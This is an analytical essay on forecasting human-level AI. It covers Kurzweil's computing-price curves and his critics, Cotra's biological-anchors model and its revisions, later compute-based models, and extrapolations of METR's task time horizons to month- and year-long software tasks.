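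In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which is the doubling time he gives. Critics who expected the trend to stop soon after 2005 were wrong. But his 2001 curve implied growth of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is about twenty times the actual growth.

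Kurzweil now describes the curve differently. In 2001 he stressed that he "didn't get a straight line" when he plotted the machines on a logarithmic scale, and that the upward bend showed that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. In the 2024 book he describes a "roughly straight line" from 1939 to 2023, and in an interview with Science Friday he called it "absolutely straight". A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the doubling time is constant. Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* quotes him as saying that the total increase since 1939 is 20 quadrillion, or one doubling every 19 months on average. The pace since 2005 is a little faster, but nowhere near a doubling time of one year that keeps getting shorter.

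Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds even slower growth. Its older study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. *Chip performance per dollar* puts the increase for AI chips at about 49% a year from early 2023 to late 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch AI's results differ from Kurzweil's partly because he plots the best value available at any time, while Epoch AI averages over what buyers spent, mostly on Nvidia's expensive hardware.

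*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) defended the original curve by arguing that a few years of data capture a single technology as it flattens out, whereas the bending curve had held for 123 years. It predicted that computing would become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with 10 times if growth were exponential, and put the doubling time at 0.93 years and falling. At that pace, performance per dollar would have risen about eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025, but Epoch AI's figures show a threefold rise. A new technology could still make up the lost ground by 2030, but it would have to arrive very soon.

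The same post lists several chips from 2023 that performed between 5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^14 simple operations per second for every $1,000 of their price. A commenter objected that the special-purpose circuits of one gaming card reach about 8 × 10^14. Kurzweil had expected 2 × 10^16 by 2023, assuming the simple calculations that neural networks use, so his prediction was too high by a factor of between 25 and 400. If a brain needs only 10^14 operations per second, then $1,000 did buy that much computation in about 2023, as he had predicted, but only because he lowered his estimate of what a brain needs by a factor of 200.

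The table below repeats Kurzweil's 2045 calculation starting from 2023, assuming that $1,000 bought 10^14 calculations per second that year and keeping his figure of $10^12 for yearly spending. It shows when the computing capacity produced in one year would reach a billion times that of ten billion human brains.

| Doubling time | If a brain needs 10^16 | If a brain needs 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months (Kurzweil, 2024) | 2076 | 2067 |
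| 1.7 years (Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025) | 2091 | 2079 |
| 2.46 years (Epoch AI, older study) | 2121 | 2105 |

Spending ten times as much would remove the need for 3.3 doublings, which would bring the threshold forward by only about four years at Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months. Without the extra spending, the doubling time would have to average seven or eight months from 2023 onwards to reach the threshold by 2045.

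In the 2024 book, Kurzweil instead describes 2045 as the time by which people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud. This is an easier target than producing a billion humanities' worth of hardware every year. Giving eight billion people a million times the capacity of a 10^14 brain takes about 8 × 10^29 calculations per second. At 16 months per doubling, one year's production would reach that level in about 2054, so 2045 is not far off for the hardware if we accept the new target. But the date has stayed the same while the target, the brain estimate and the shape of the curve have all changed, so it was probably never based closely on the data. The new target also requires a way of connecting all those brains, which no price curve measures.

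### Hand-picked milestones and the missing knee

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has criticised Kurzweil's argument for two decades, although he used the same kind of evidence. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis compiled a history of the universe by merging thirteen sources, including his own list, into a set of "canonical milestones". Each milestone's date is generally the average of the dates of a cluster of related events.

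Any such list will tend to show acceleration because people remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose that historians recall about as many important events from the last 10 years as from the 90 before that, and as many again from the 900 before those. The intervals between events will then shrink steadily up to the date of the list, whatever the true rate of change. A list made the same way in 1500 would have shown history speeding up towards 1500. Kurzweil replies that lists by many different authors show the same pattern. Combining them removes one person's quirks, but not a bias that all the authors share.

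Modis also objects to the idea that the curve has reached a "knee", the point where growth starts to look explosive. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) argues that every real-world exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The knee can come no later than about 13% of the way to the curve's ceiling, because beyond that the S-curve visibly departs from the exponential. From there the quantity can grow only about eightfold (100/13 ≈ 7.7), which Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* rounds to one order of magnitude.

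This limit depends on the knee being a real feature of the trend, but an exponential curve has no knee. If you plot ten doublings on an ordinary scale, the line looks flat for most of its length and then rises sharply near the right-hand edge. If you plot twenty, the sharp rise moves to the new edge, and the earlier one looks flat. Someone who saw a knee in computing power in 2005 and followed Modis's rule would have expected at most another eightfold increase, but by Kurzweil's figures the increase was more than 11,000-fold. The same point counts against Kurzweil's 2024 claim that we had entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s, because an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and has no steepening part.

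Kurzweil had already answered the more general argument about S-curves in 2001 by pointing to at least four paradigm shifts that had kept computing growing exponentially. He accepted that matter and energy set a limit, but did not expect computing to approach it this century. So he and Modis disagree mostly about how high the ceiling is. We can't tell who is right from the curve alone, because an S-curve that has reached 1% of its ceiling is still within about 1% of a pure exponential.

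Modis proposed a test in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. If his milestone series were exponential, new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he noted that none had. If the series follows an S-curve, the next milestone is due around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones are only weak evidence against ever faster change, because a critic could easily nominate the smartphone or deep learning as one of them, and no agreed rule excludes either.

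Other critics overstate the acceleration. Kurzweil said that the world would make another twentieth century's worth of progress in 14 years, and then again in 7. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the halving. The sum 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on never exceeds 28 years, so progress would become infinite by 2028, which is absurd. But Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives successive periods of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These periods shrink by a smaller proportion each time instead of halving, and their sum has no limit.

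### Software and the complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the obstacle to machine intelligence was software, not hardware. If they were right, these disputes about curves don't matter for the date. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain scientifically in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build an equivalent from scratch. They thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045 unless science accelerated massively.

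They expected science to slow down instead, because of a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", since each closer look reveals more variation between neurons. In Kurzweil's terms, this is an argument for diminishing returns. They did not rule out a singularity, but in a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they expected it to be "a very long time coming".

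Kurzweil's 2005 book calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and software "even more critical". He argued that the software would arrive in time because brain research is also advancing exponentially, with the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases doubling about once a year. However, better pictures of the brain do not guarantee a better understanding of it, and AI Impacts points out that he never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with that of hardware. In his reply to Allen and Greaves, he argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as its finished wiring suggests, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. That limits the length of the instructions, but working them out from the finished brain may still take a long time, particularly because growth and experience shape much of it.

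David Chalmers, who thinks machine intelligence is possible in principle, made a similar objection in 2010. He thought software was the main bottleneck, because researchers had not come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he gave it slightly better than even odds by 2100.

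Kurzweil has so far proved closer to right than his critics on this point, though not for the reason he gave. Companies built today's language models by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, not by scanning brains. This approach is closest to the third route that Allen and Greaves considered, and the complexity of the brain did little to slow it down. Kurzweil had listed something similar in 2001, a system of neural networks that would learn by reading the world's literature, but he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario".

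His best evidence that advances in hardware lead to advances in software comes from the history of those networks. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told him in 1964 that stacking many layers of artificial neurons should overcome the limits of a single layer. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea, and for decades afterwards networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than anyone had. By Kurzweil's estimate, computing became about 2.8 billion times cheaper between 1969 and 2016, and many-layered networks began to succeed around the end of that period.

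This shows that cheap computing can make an old idea work, but not how much computing the remaining abilities need or whether the ideas for them already exist. Chalmers's point therefore still applies to whatever today's systems can't do, such as learning continuously from a few examples. If those abilities need an algorithm that nobody has thought of, we can't use a price curve to predict when someone will find it.

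### If human-level AI does arrive around 2029

Kurzweil has not moved either date. Asked in 2024 whether the singularity might come before 2045, he told Science Friday that he was "sticking with that prediction". In a more recent conversation, reported in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said he still predicts AGI for 2029. He expects systems in 2026 to remind people of AGI without convincing them, and thinks people may be convinced in 2027 or 2028. Some people in the industry now consider the 2029 date cautious, though it was an extreme position thirty years ago. It has a fair chance of being close, however his many other predictions have turned out.

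If machines reach human-level intelligence around 2029, as Kurzweil predicted in 1999, his method will deserve some credit. He kept to that date when most experts thought it far too early, and his reasoning that cheaper computing would make new kinds of AI possible has partly held up. A forecaster who picked a year at random from the twenty-first century would have only about a 7% chance of being within three years of the correct one.

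But there were many forecasters, and we remember the ones who look right. If twenty people each picked a year at random from a 100-year span, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of them came within three years of the correct date. An arrival in 2029 would also fall within Vinge's window, which he reached with a much looser argument. Good reasoned about machines at least as carefully as Kurzweil or Vinge, but he predicted the wrong century.

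How the forecast came true would also matter. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of hardware to match a brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and people to learn the software largely from neuroscience. Instead, companies spend billions of dollars on data centres, which makes up for prices falling more slowly than he expected, and train networks that draw only a little on brain research. His curve did not include spending on that scale for a single system. An arrival in 2029 would then mean that several errors had roughly cancelled out, which may not happen again.

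If machines matched human intelligence in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, that would give little support to his date of 2045. It would show that some amount of computation, with the right software, is enough to match a person. The later date also requires the price of computing to fall about twice as fast as it does now for another 16 years, and it depends on a billionfold threshold that Kurzweil chose himself. Machines that match people could conceivably bring about this faster progress by designing better chips, which is Good's argument from 1965. Evaluating that argument requires knowing how quickly such machines can improve hardware, and price data from 1890 to 2023 can't show this because the machines didn't exist then.

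## Estimating the computation needed from the brain and evolution

Kurzweil compared the computing power that money can buy with the power needed to run a brain. Modern AI systems also have to learn, which takes far more computation than answering a question once trained. An adult brain has already learned, in childhood and arguably also over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so comparing only the power needed to run it leaves out most of the computation required. The dates from such comparisons have also changed a lot. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040.

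In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the computation needed for learning. Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative model would need, and when someone could afford it. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research.

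### Six anchors

Cotra uses "anchor" to mean a biological quantity that may be close to the compute needed to train a model. She estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, between Kurzweil's 2005 and 2024 figures.

The human-lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up. A billion seconds (about 32 years) at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, mainly because AI systems learn less efficiently than children. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She then discounted the low end of the resulting range, because companies could already have afforded training runs of that size and nobody had produced a transformative model. That moved the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

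Three more anchors assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size, trained with the methods of 2020. The calculation is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model performs per second when working at human speed. Cotra used 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. *N* is the number of examples the model learns from, which grows with the size of the network. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might not get it for years.

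Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and used three ranges with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Her short-horizon estimate of roughly 10^31 FLOP corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 examples, since 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^31. The medium horizon gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP and the long horizon 10^38 FLOP.

The genome anchor keeps a horizon of years but assumes a much smaller model, with one parameter (an adjustable number in a network) for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome, instead of 3 × 10^14 parameters. The median is then 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as large as ours. By the same reasoning, about $2.25 million of computation should have been enough to train a small network to pick up unfamiliar video games quickly, which researchers had tried and failed to do.

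The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each performing about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

### From an anchor to a date

Three trends determine when someone could afford an anchor:

- **Hardware price.** Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years.
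- **Algorithmic efficiency.** Better methods would halve the computation needed for the same result every two to three years.
- **Willingness to spend.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The figure would then double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP, and grow with the economy after that.

Here is a simplified version of the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor:

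1. By 2025, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26.
2. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, they are four times as efficient as in 2020. The run is therefore worth 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods.
3. The anchor requires 3 × 10^34, or about 24 more doublings.
4. Hardware and algorithms each supply 0.4 doublings a year and spending supplies 0.5, for a total of 1.3. At that pace, 24 doublings take between 18 and 19 years.
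5. Spending reaches its limit in about 2042 and then slows, which adds nearly a year. The date is 2044.

The table repeats this for every anchor, with the probability Cotra gave each one.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2041 |
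| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2058 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2070 |
| More than any anchor | Unknown | 10% | Not this century |

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the last row covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. Cotra's full model also puts a wide range around each median. For example, half of the medium-horizon range is still unaffordable in 2044, which helps to explain why her overall median was later, at about 2050. These dates are when someone could afford the training run, and building the model might take longer.

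### The revisions

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040. She raised her estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that she now required less of a transformative model. In 2020 she had assumed that it would have to do nearly all remote work, but she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. If people would take ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year. She also thought that models could learn programming with short horizons, so she gave more weight to the anchors that needed less computation.

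Cotra revised the trends as well. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting this adds 3.3 doublings, which makes the nearer dates in the table about two and a half years earlier. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research money, and AI to speed up some of the research.

Cotra, however, took DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study as a reason for later dates. The study found that developers get more from a fixed computing budget if they train smaller models on more data. Cotra's method sets the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. A reader objected that a more efficient way to train models could hardly delay AI. Both were right given their assumptions, because Chinchilla raised the recommended amount of training for a model of a given size but lowered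 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Whether the study implies earlier or later dates therefore depends on whether matching the brain's size is the right goal.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the predictions about software engineering she had made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative". Those predictions did not come from the anchors, but her reassessment shows that even someone who had shortened her timelines by a decade could be surprised within weeks.

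### Whether the brain tells us what a machine needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks nobody should use biological anchors. In Scott Alexander's account (*Biological Anchors*, 2022), Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computation shows what the brain's own design requires, and that a different design may need far more or far less. Similarly, studying the eye would not tell an engineer how much effort it takes to build a telescope.

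Cotra did try to allow for differences in design, using the AI researcher Paul Christiano's comparisons of human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. This suggests that what nature needs to build and run something can be a rough guide to what we would need. But the comparison leaves out whatever people tried and failed to build.

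Yudkowsky also expected people to discover new paradigms, which a smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency would miss. Improving existing methods might never make a transformative model affordable, while a new method might do so suddenly. He concluded that Cotra's dates were too late, because researchers who faced a thirty-year wait with current methods would look for better ones and probably find them.

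Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method while agreeing with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him. In his view, available computation will probably grow this century from too little to run a brain-sized model to enough for even very demanding anchors. If algorithms then become the obstacle, people will have decades and strong incentives to improve them.

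This argument supports a late limit better than an early one. If transformative AI needs at most 10^41 FLOP, and that much computation becomes affordable in 2070, a forecaster has some reason to expect it this century. Cotra supported the upper limit with the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. By her estimate, its entire training used less computation than evolution performed in one second, yet it could do much more than the earliest animals with neurons. But the anchors rule out very few early dates. Cotra gave small training runs a low probability of being enough mostly because nobody had yet made one work, and that doesn't show whether someone would find a design that needed less computation the following year.

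### How much rests on judgement

The largest anchor in the table is 10^13 times the smallest. Someone who accepted all of Cotra's calculations but put all their weight on the short-horizon anchor would expect an affordable model in 2035, while someone who put it all on the evolution anchor would expect one in 2070. Cotra said her weights depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

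The horizon length alone can move the date by more than a decade. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on, up to tasks that last 32 years. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years. That is an increase of about 150,000 times, or 17 doublings, which take 13 years at the pace in the worked example. Nobody had measured the right share or knew whether training would follow this pattern.

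The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, his main objection was to how Cotra combined the anchors. She treated them as competing hypotheses and averaged their probabilities. The alternative is to treat them as separate measurements of one quantity and give more weight to the more precise ones. Two equally uncertain estimates of 10^31 and 10^38 would then combine into about 3 × 10^34, with a narrower range than either alone. Cotra's approach seems better here because the anchors rest on incompatible assumptions about how learning works, but its result is only as reliable as the weight given to each anchor.

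*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects more broadly to mixing the anchors. It argues that averaging helps when the methods are sound and their errors are random, but not when the guesses have no connection to the answer. Nematodes supply most of the computation in the evolution anchor, and it is hard to see what they have to do with the computation needed to train an AI model. The paper adds that an analyst who included such a figure may have chosen the other figures badly too.

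Alexander (2026) anticipated this objection in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out. If you keep only the most plausible one, the medium-horizon anchor (a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days), the forecast barely changes. The table roughly supports this, so including the nematodes did little to distort the median. The medium-horizon anchor could still be wrong, because it depends on an estimate of the brain's computation and a guess about the horizon.

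Karnofsky himself acknowledged in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the method's many assumptions are a reason to doubt its reliability. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued that Cotra was overconfident because she used single values for some trends. If she had used ranges for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency, her forecast would have given more probability to early dates.

### What happened to the trends

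Cotra's inputs implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the outside estimate of about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released that year. GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23 in 2020. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Developers often keep the figures for their strongest models secret, so larger runs may exist. The match was also partly luck, because at the corrected hardware price Cotra's $1 billion would have bought nearly ten times as much computation.

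Cotra did much worse on algorithms. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

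Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with later Epoch AI data, cited in John Crox's 2025 review of a similar model. Algorithmic efficiency had grown about threefold a year, rather than the roughly 30% she had assumed. Effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander explains that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

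The threefold figure is also uncertain. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites an Epoch AI paper that found gains of 2.5 to 2.8 times a year in language modelling. It also cites a median 40-fold annual fall in the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance. Estimates of algorithmic progress published in 2025 ranged from about 3 to about 60 times a year.

These numbers measure different things. Matching last year's best model cheaply is much easier than building this year's best, since developers can copy known methods and train small models on the outputs of large ones. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins. A forecaster needs to know how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation required for something no model has yet done, and this can't be measured directly.

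The next table shows how much this matters. It starts from GPT-3 in mid-2020 and gives the date when effective compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP if physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's data.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Anchor reached in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 2037 |
| 3 times | 10.8 times | 2031 |
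| 10 times | 36 times | 2027 |
| 60 times | 216 times | 2025 |

The forecast in the last row has already failed, because the world economy is not growing at anything like 30% a year. Either the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress do not apply to the most advanced models, or the anchor is too low. We cannot determine which from the data, since a forecaster can always offset faster algorithmic progress by assuming a higher computing requirement.

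Alexander concludes that one bad input spoiled an otherwise good forecast. With Epoch AI's figures, the model that Crox reviewed predicts AGI in 2030 instead of 2043. I think his conclusion is a little generous to the method. The corrected date matches what many people now expect, but it remains untested because transformative AI has not yet arrived.

### Computation after the main training run

Cotra's anchors concern the computation used in training. Since 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them reason for longer before answering (using more "test-time compute"). They have also expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Cotra expected some reinforcement learning, and her total could include the FLOP it used, but her calculation had no separate term for gains from longer reasoning.

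*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats test-time compute as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Test-time compute changed how performance grows with computation, the relationship Cotra relied on. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5's base model was probably not much better than its predecessors', and that OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning than from more initial training.

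Alexander accepts that progress sped up in 2024 but thinks the change was too small to count as a new paradigm. A commenter on the reply to his article agreed, estimating that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost free. But the commenter argued that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, and that reinforcement learning is at least a thousand times less efficient than initial training. If so, these methods gave a large boost that developers can't easily repeat. Either way, training FLOP is now a weaker guide to what a model can do, because two models with the same total may differ greatly in their reinforcement learning and in how long they can reason.

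### Compute-based models since the report

Later forecasters kept the idea of effective compute but changed how they estimated its growth and the amount required. Epoch AI's *Projecting Compute Trends* replaced Cotra's separate forecasts of hardware prices and spending with about 70 years of data on the computation used in training runs. Those data reflect both prices and spending but not algorithmic progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

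Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* bases its estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. These laws are measured relationships between training computation and how well a model predicts text. As computation grows, it takes longer passages to tell a model's writing from a person's. If nobody could tell the difference over the length of a scientific paper, the model could presumably do the intellectual work of writing one. The computation needed to reach that point serves as an upper limit, since a model might do the work well without imitating people so closely. This approach avoids Yudkowsky's objection about different designs, but it extends the scaling laws far beyond the models on which researchers measured them.

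The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its estimate of the computation needed on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Its original model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimates how long a task such a system could complete, and then how much effective compute it takes to reach that length. An update in August 2026 moved the predicted dates slightly earlier. This approach at least starts from what AI systems do, but an AI that replaces programmers could still fall short of people in many other areas.

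*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) connects task length to computation more tightly by assuming that investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Task length and computation both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and the model implies that these rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computation would also halve that of task length. Under OpenAI's projections for its computing, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The evidence for this link is limited, because two quantities that both grew steadily over the same six years would look proportional even if something else had driven one of them.

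Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s, and call for independent tests of the most influential models. Such tests should be easier than they were for Cotra's report, because people can check every few months whether AI systems are completing longer tasks at the predicted rate, while nobody can directly check whether a machine needs as much computation as evolution used.

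## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasts based on task length mostly use data from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. On software tasks, the time horizon at 50% success has grown from two seconds in 2019 to at least 16 hours in 2026, and forecasters can extend this trend to estimate when it will reach a month or a year.

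Forecasters using this method don't have to estimate the brain's computing power, but they still have to choose a threshold task length and explain why an AI that reaches it would have human-level intelligence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related fields. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast, takes about eight hours.

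METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks and timed them. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For tasks without a usable human time, researchers estimated the length.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

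*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the odds on a one-hour task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

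A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. A system with that horizon does not have an even chance of solving every 16-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

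### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50% horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a revised suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days |
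| Original suite, with later models | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| Original suite, with later models | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| Original suite, with later models | Since 2024 | 109 days | None given |
| Revised suite, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | None given |
| Revised suite, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Revised suite, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | None given |

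The horizon has grown faster since 2024 on both suites, but how much faster depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to the revised suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the recent trend steeper even though the models had not changed. The 89-day figure is also based on only two years of models.

In March 2026 METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This hardly changes the trend, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the uncorrected horizons doubled about eight times in two years, the correction raises the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

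### From 16 hours to a working year

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a threshold of *T* hours takes log₂(*T*/16) doublings. A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0. The starting date in the table is April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model.

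| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (early 2027) | 20 months (end of 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (mid-2027) | 28 months (August 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (spring 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

A doubling time of four months is close to the 131-day trend since 2023. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that AI would be able to do month-long tasks around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Even the slowest row in the table now gives an earlier date, because the time horizon grew faster than their long-run trend after they published.

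All these dates are for 50% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, a quarter of its 16-hour horizon at 50%. Requiring 80% success therefore delays each date by two doublings, which is 6, 8 or 14 months depending on the row's doubling time.

If the true horizon was 8 hours instead of 16, each date would be later by one doubling time. But using a doubling time of seven months instead of 89 days makes the date for year-long tasks more than two years later.

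### Why the latest horizons are hard to read

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and the best models now complete many of the hardest. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

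Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about 15 months.

The estimate is also sensitive to the statistics. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better. The horizon fell because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on very easy tasks. METR also calculated that correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the 12-hour figure by 25% to 40%.

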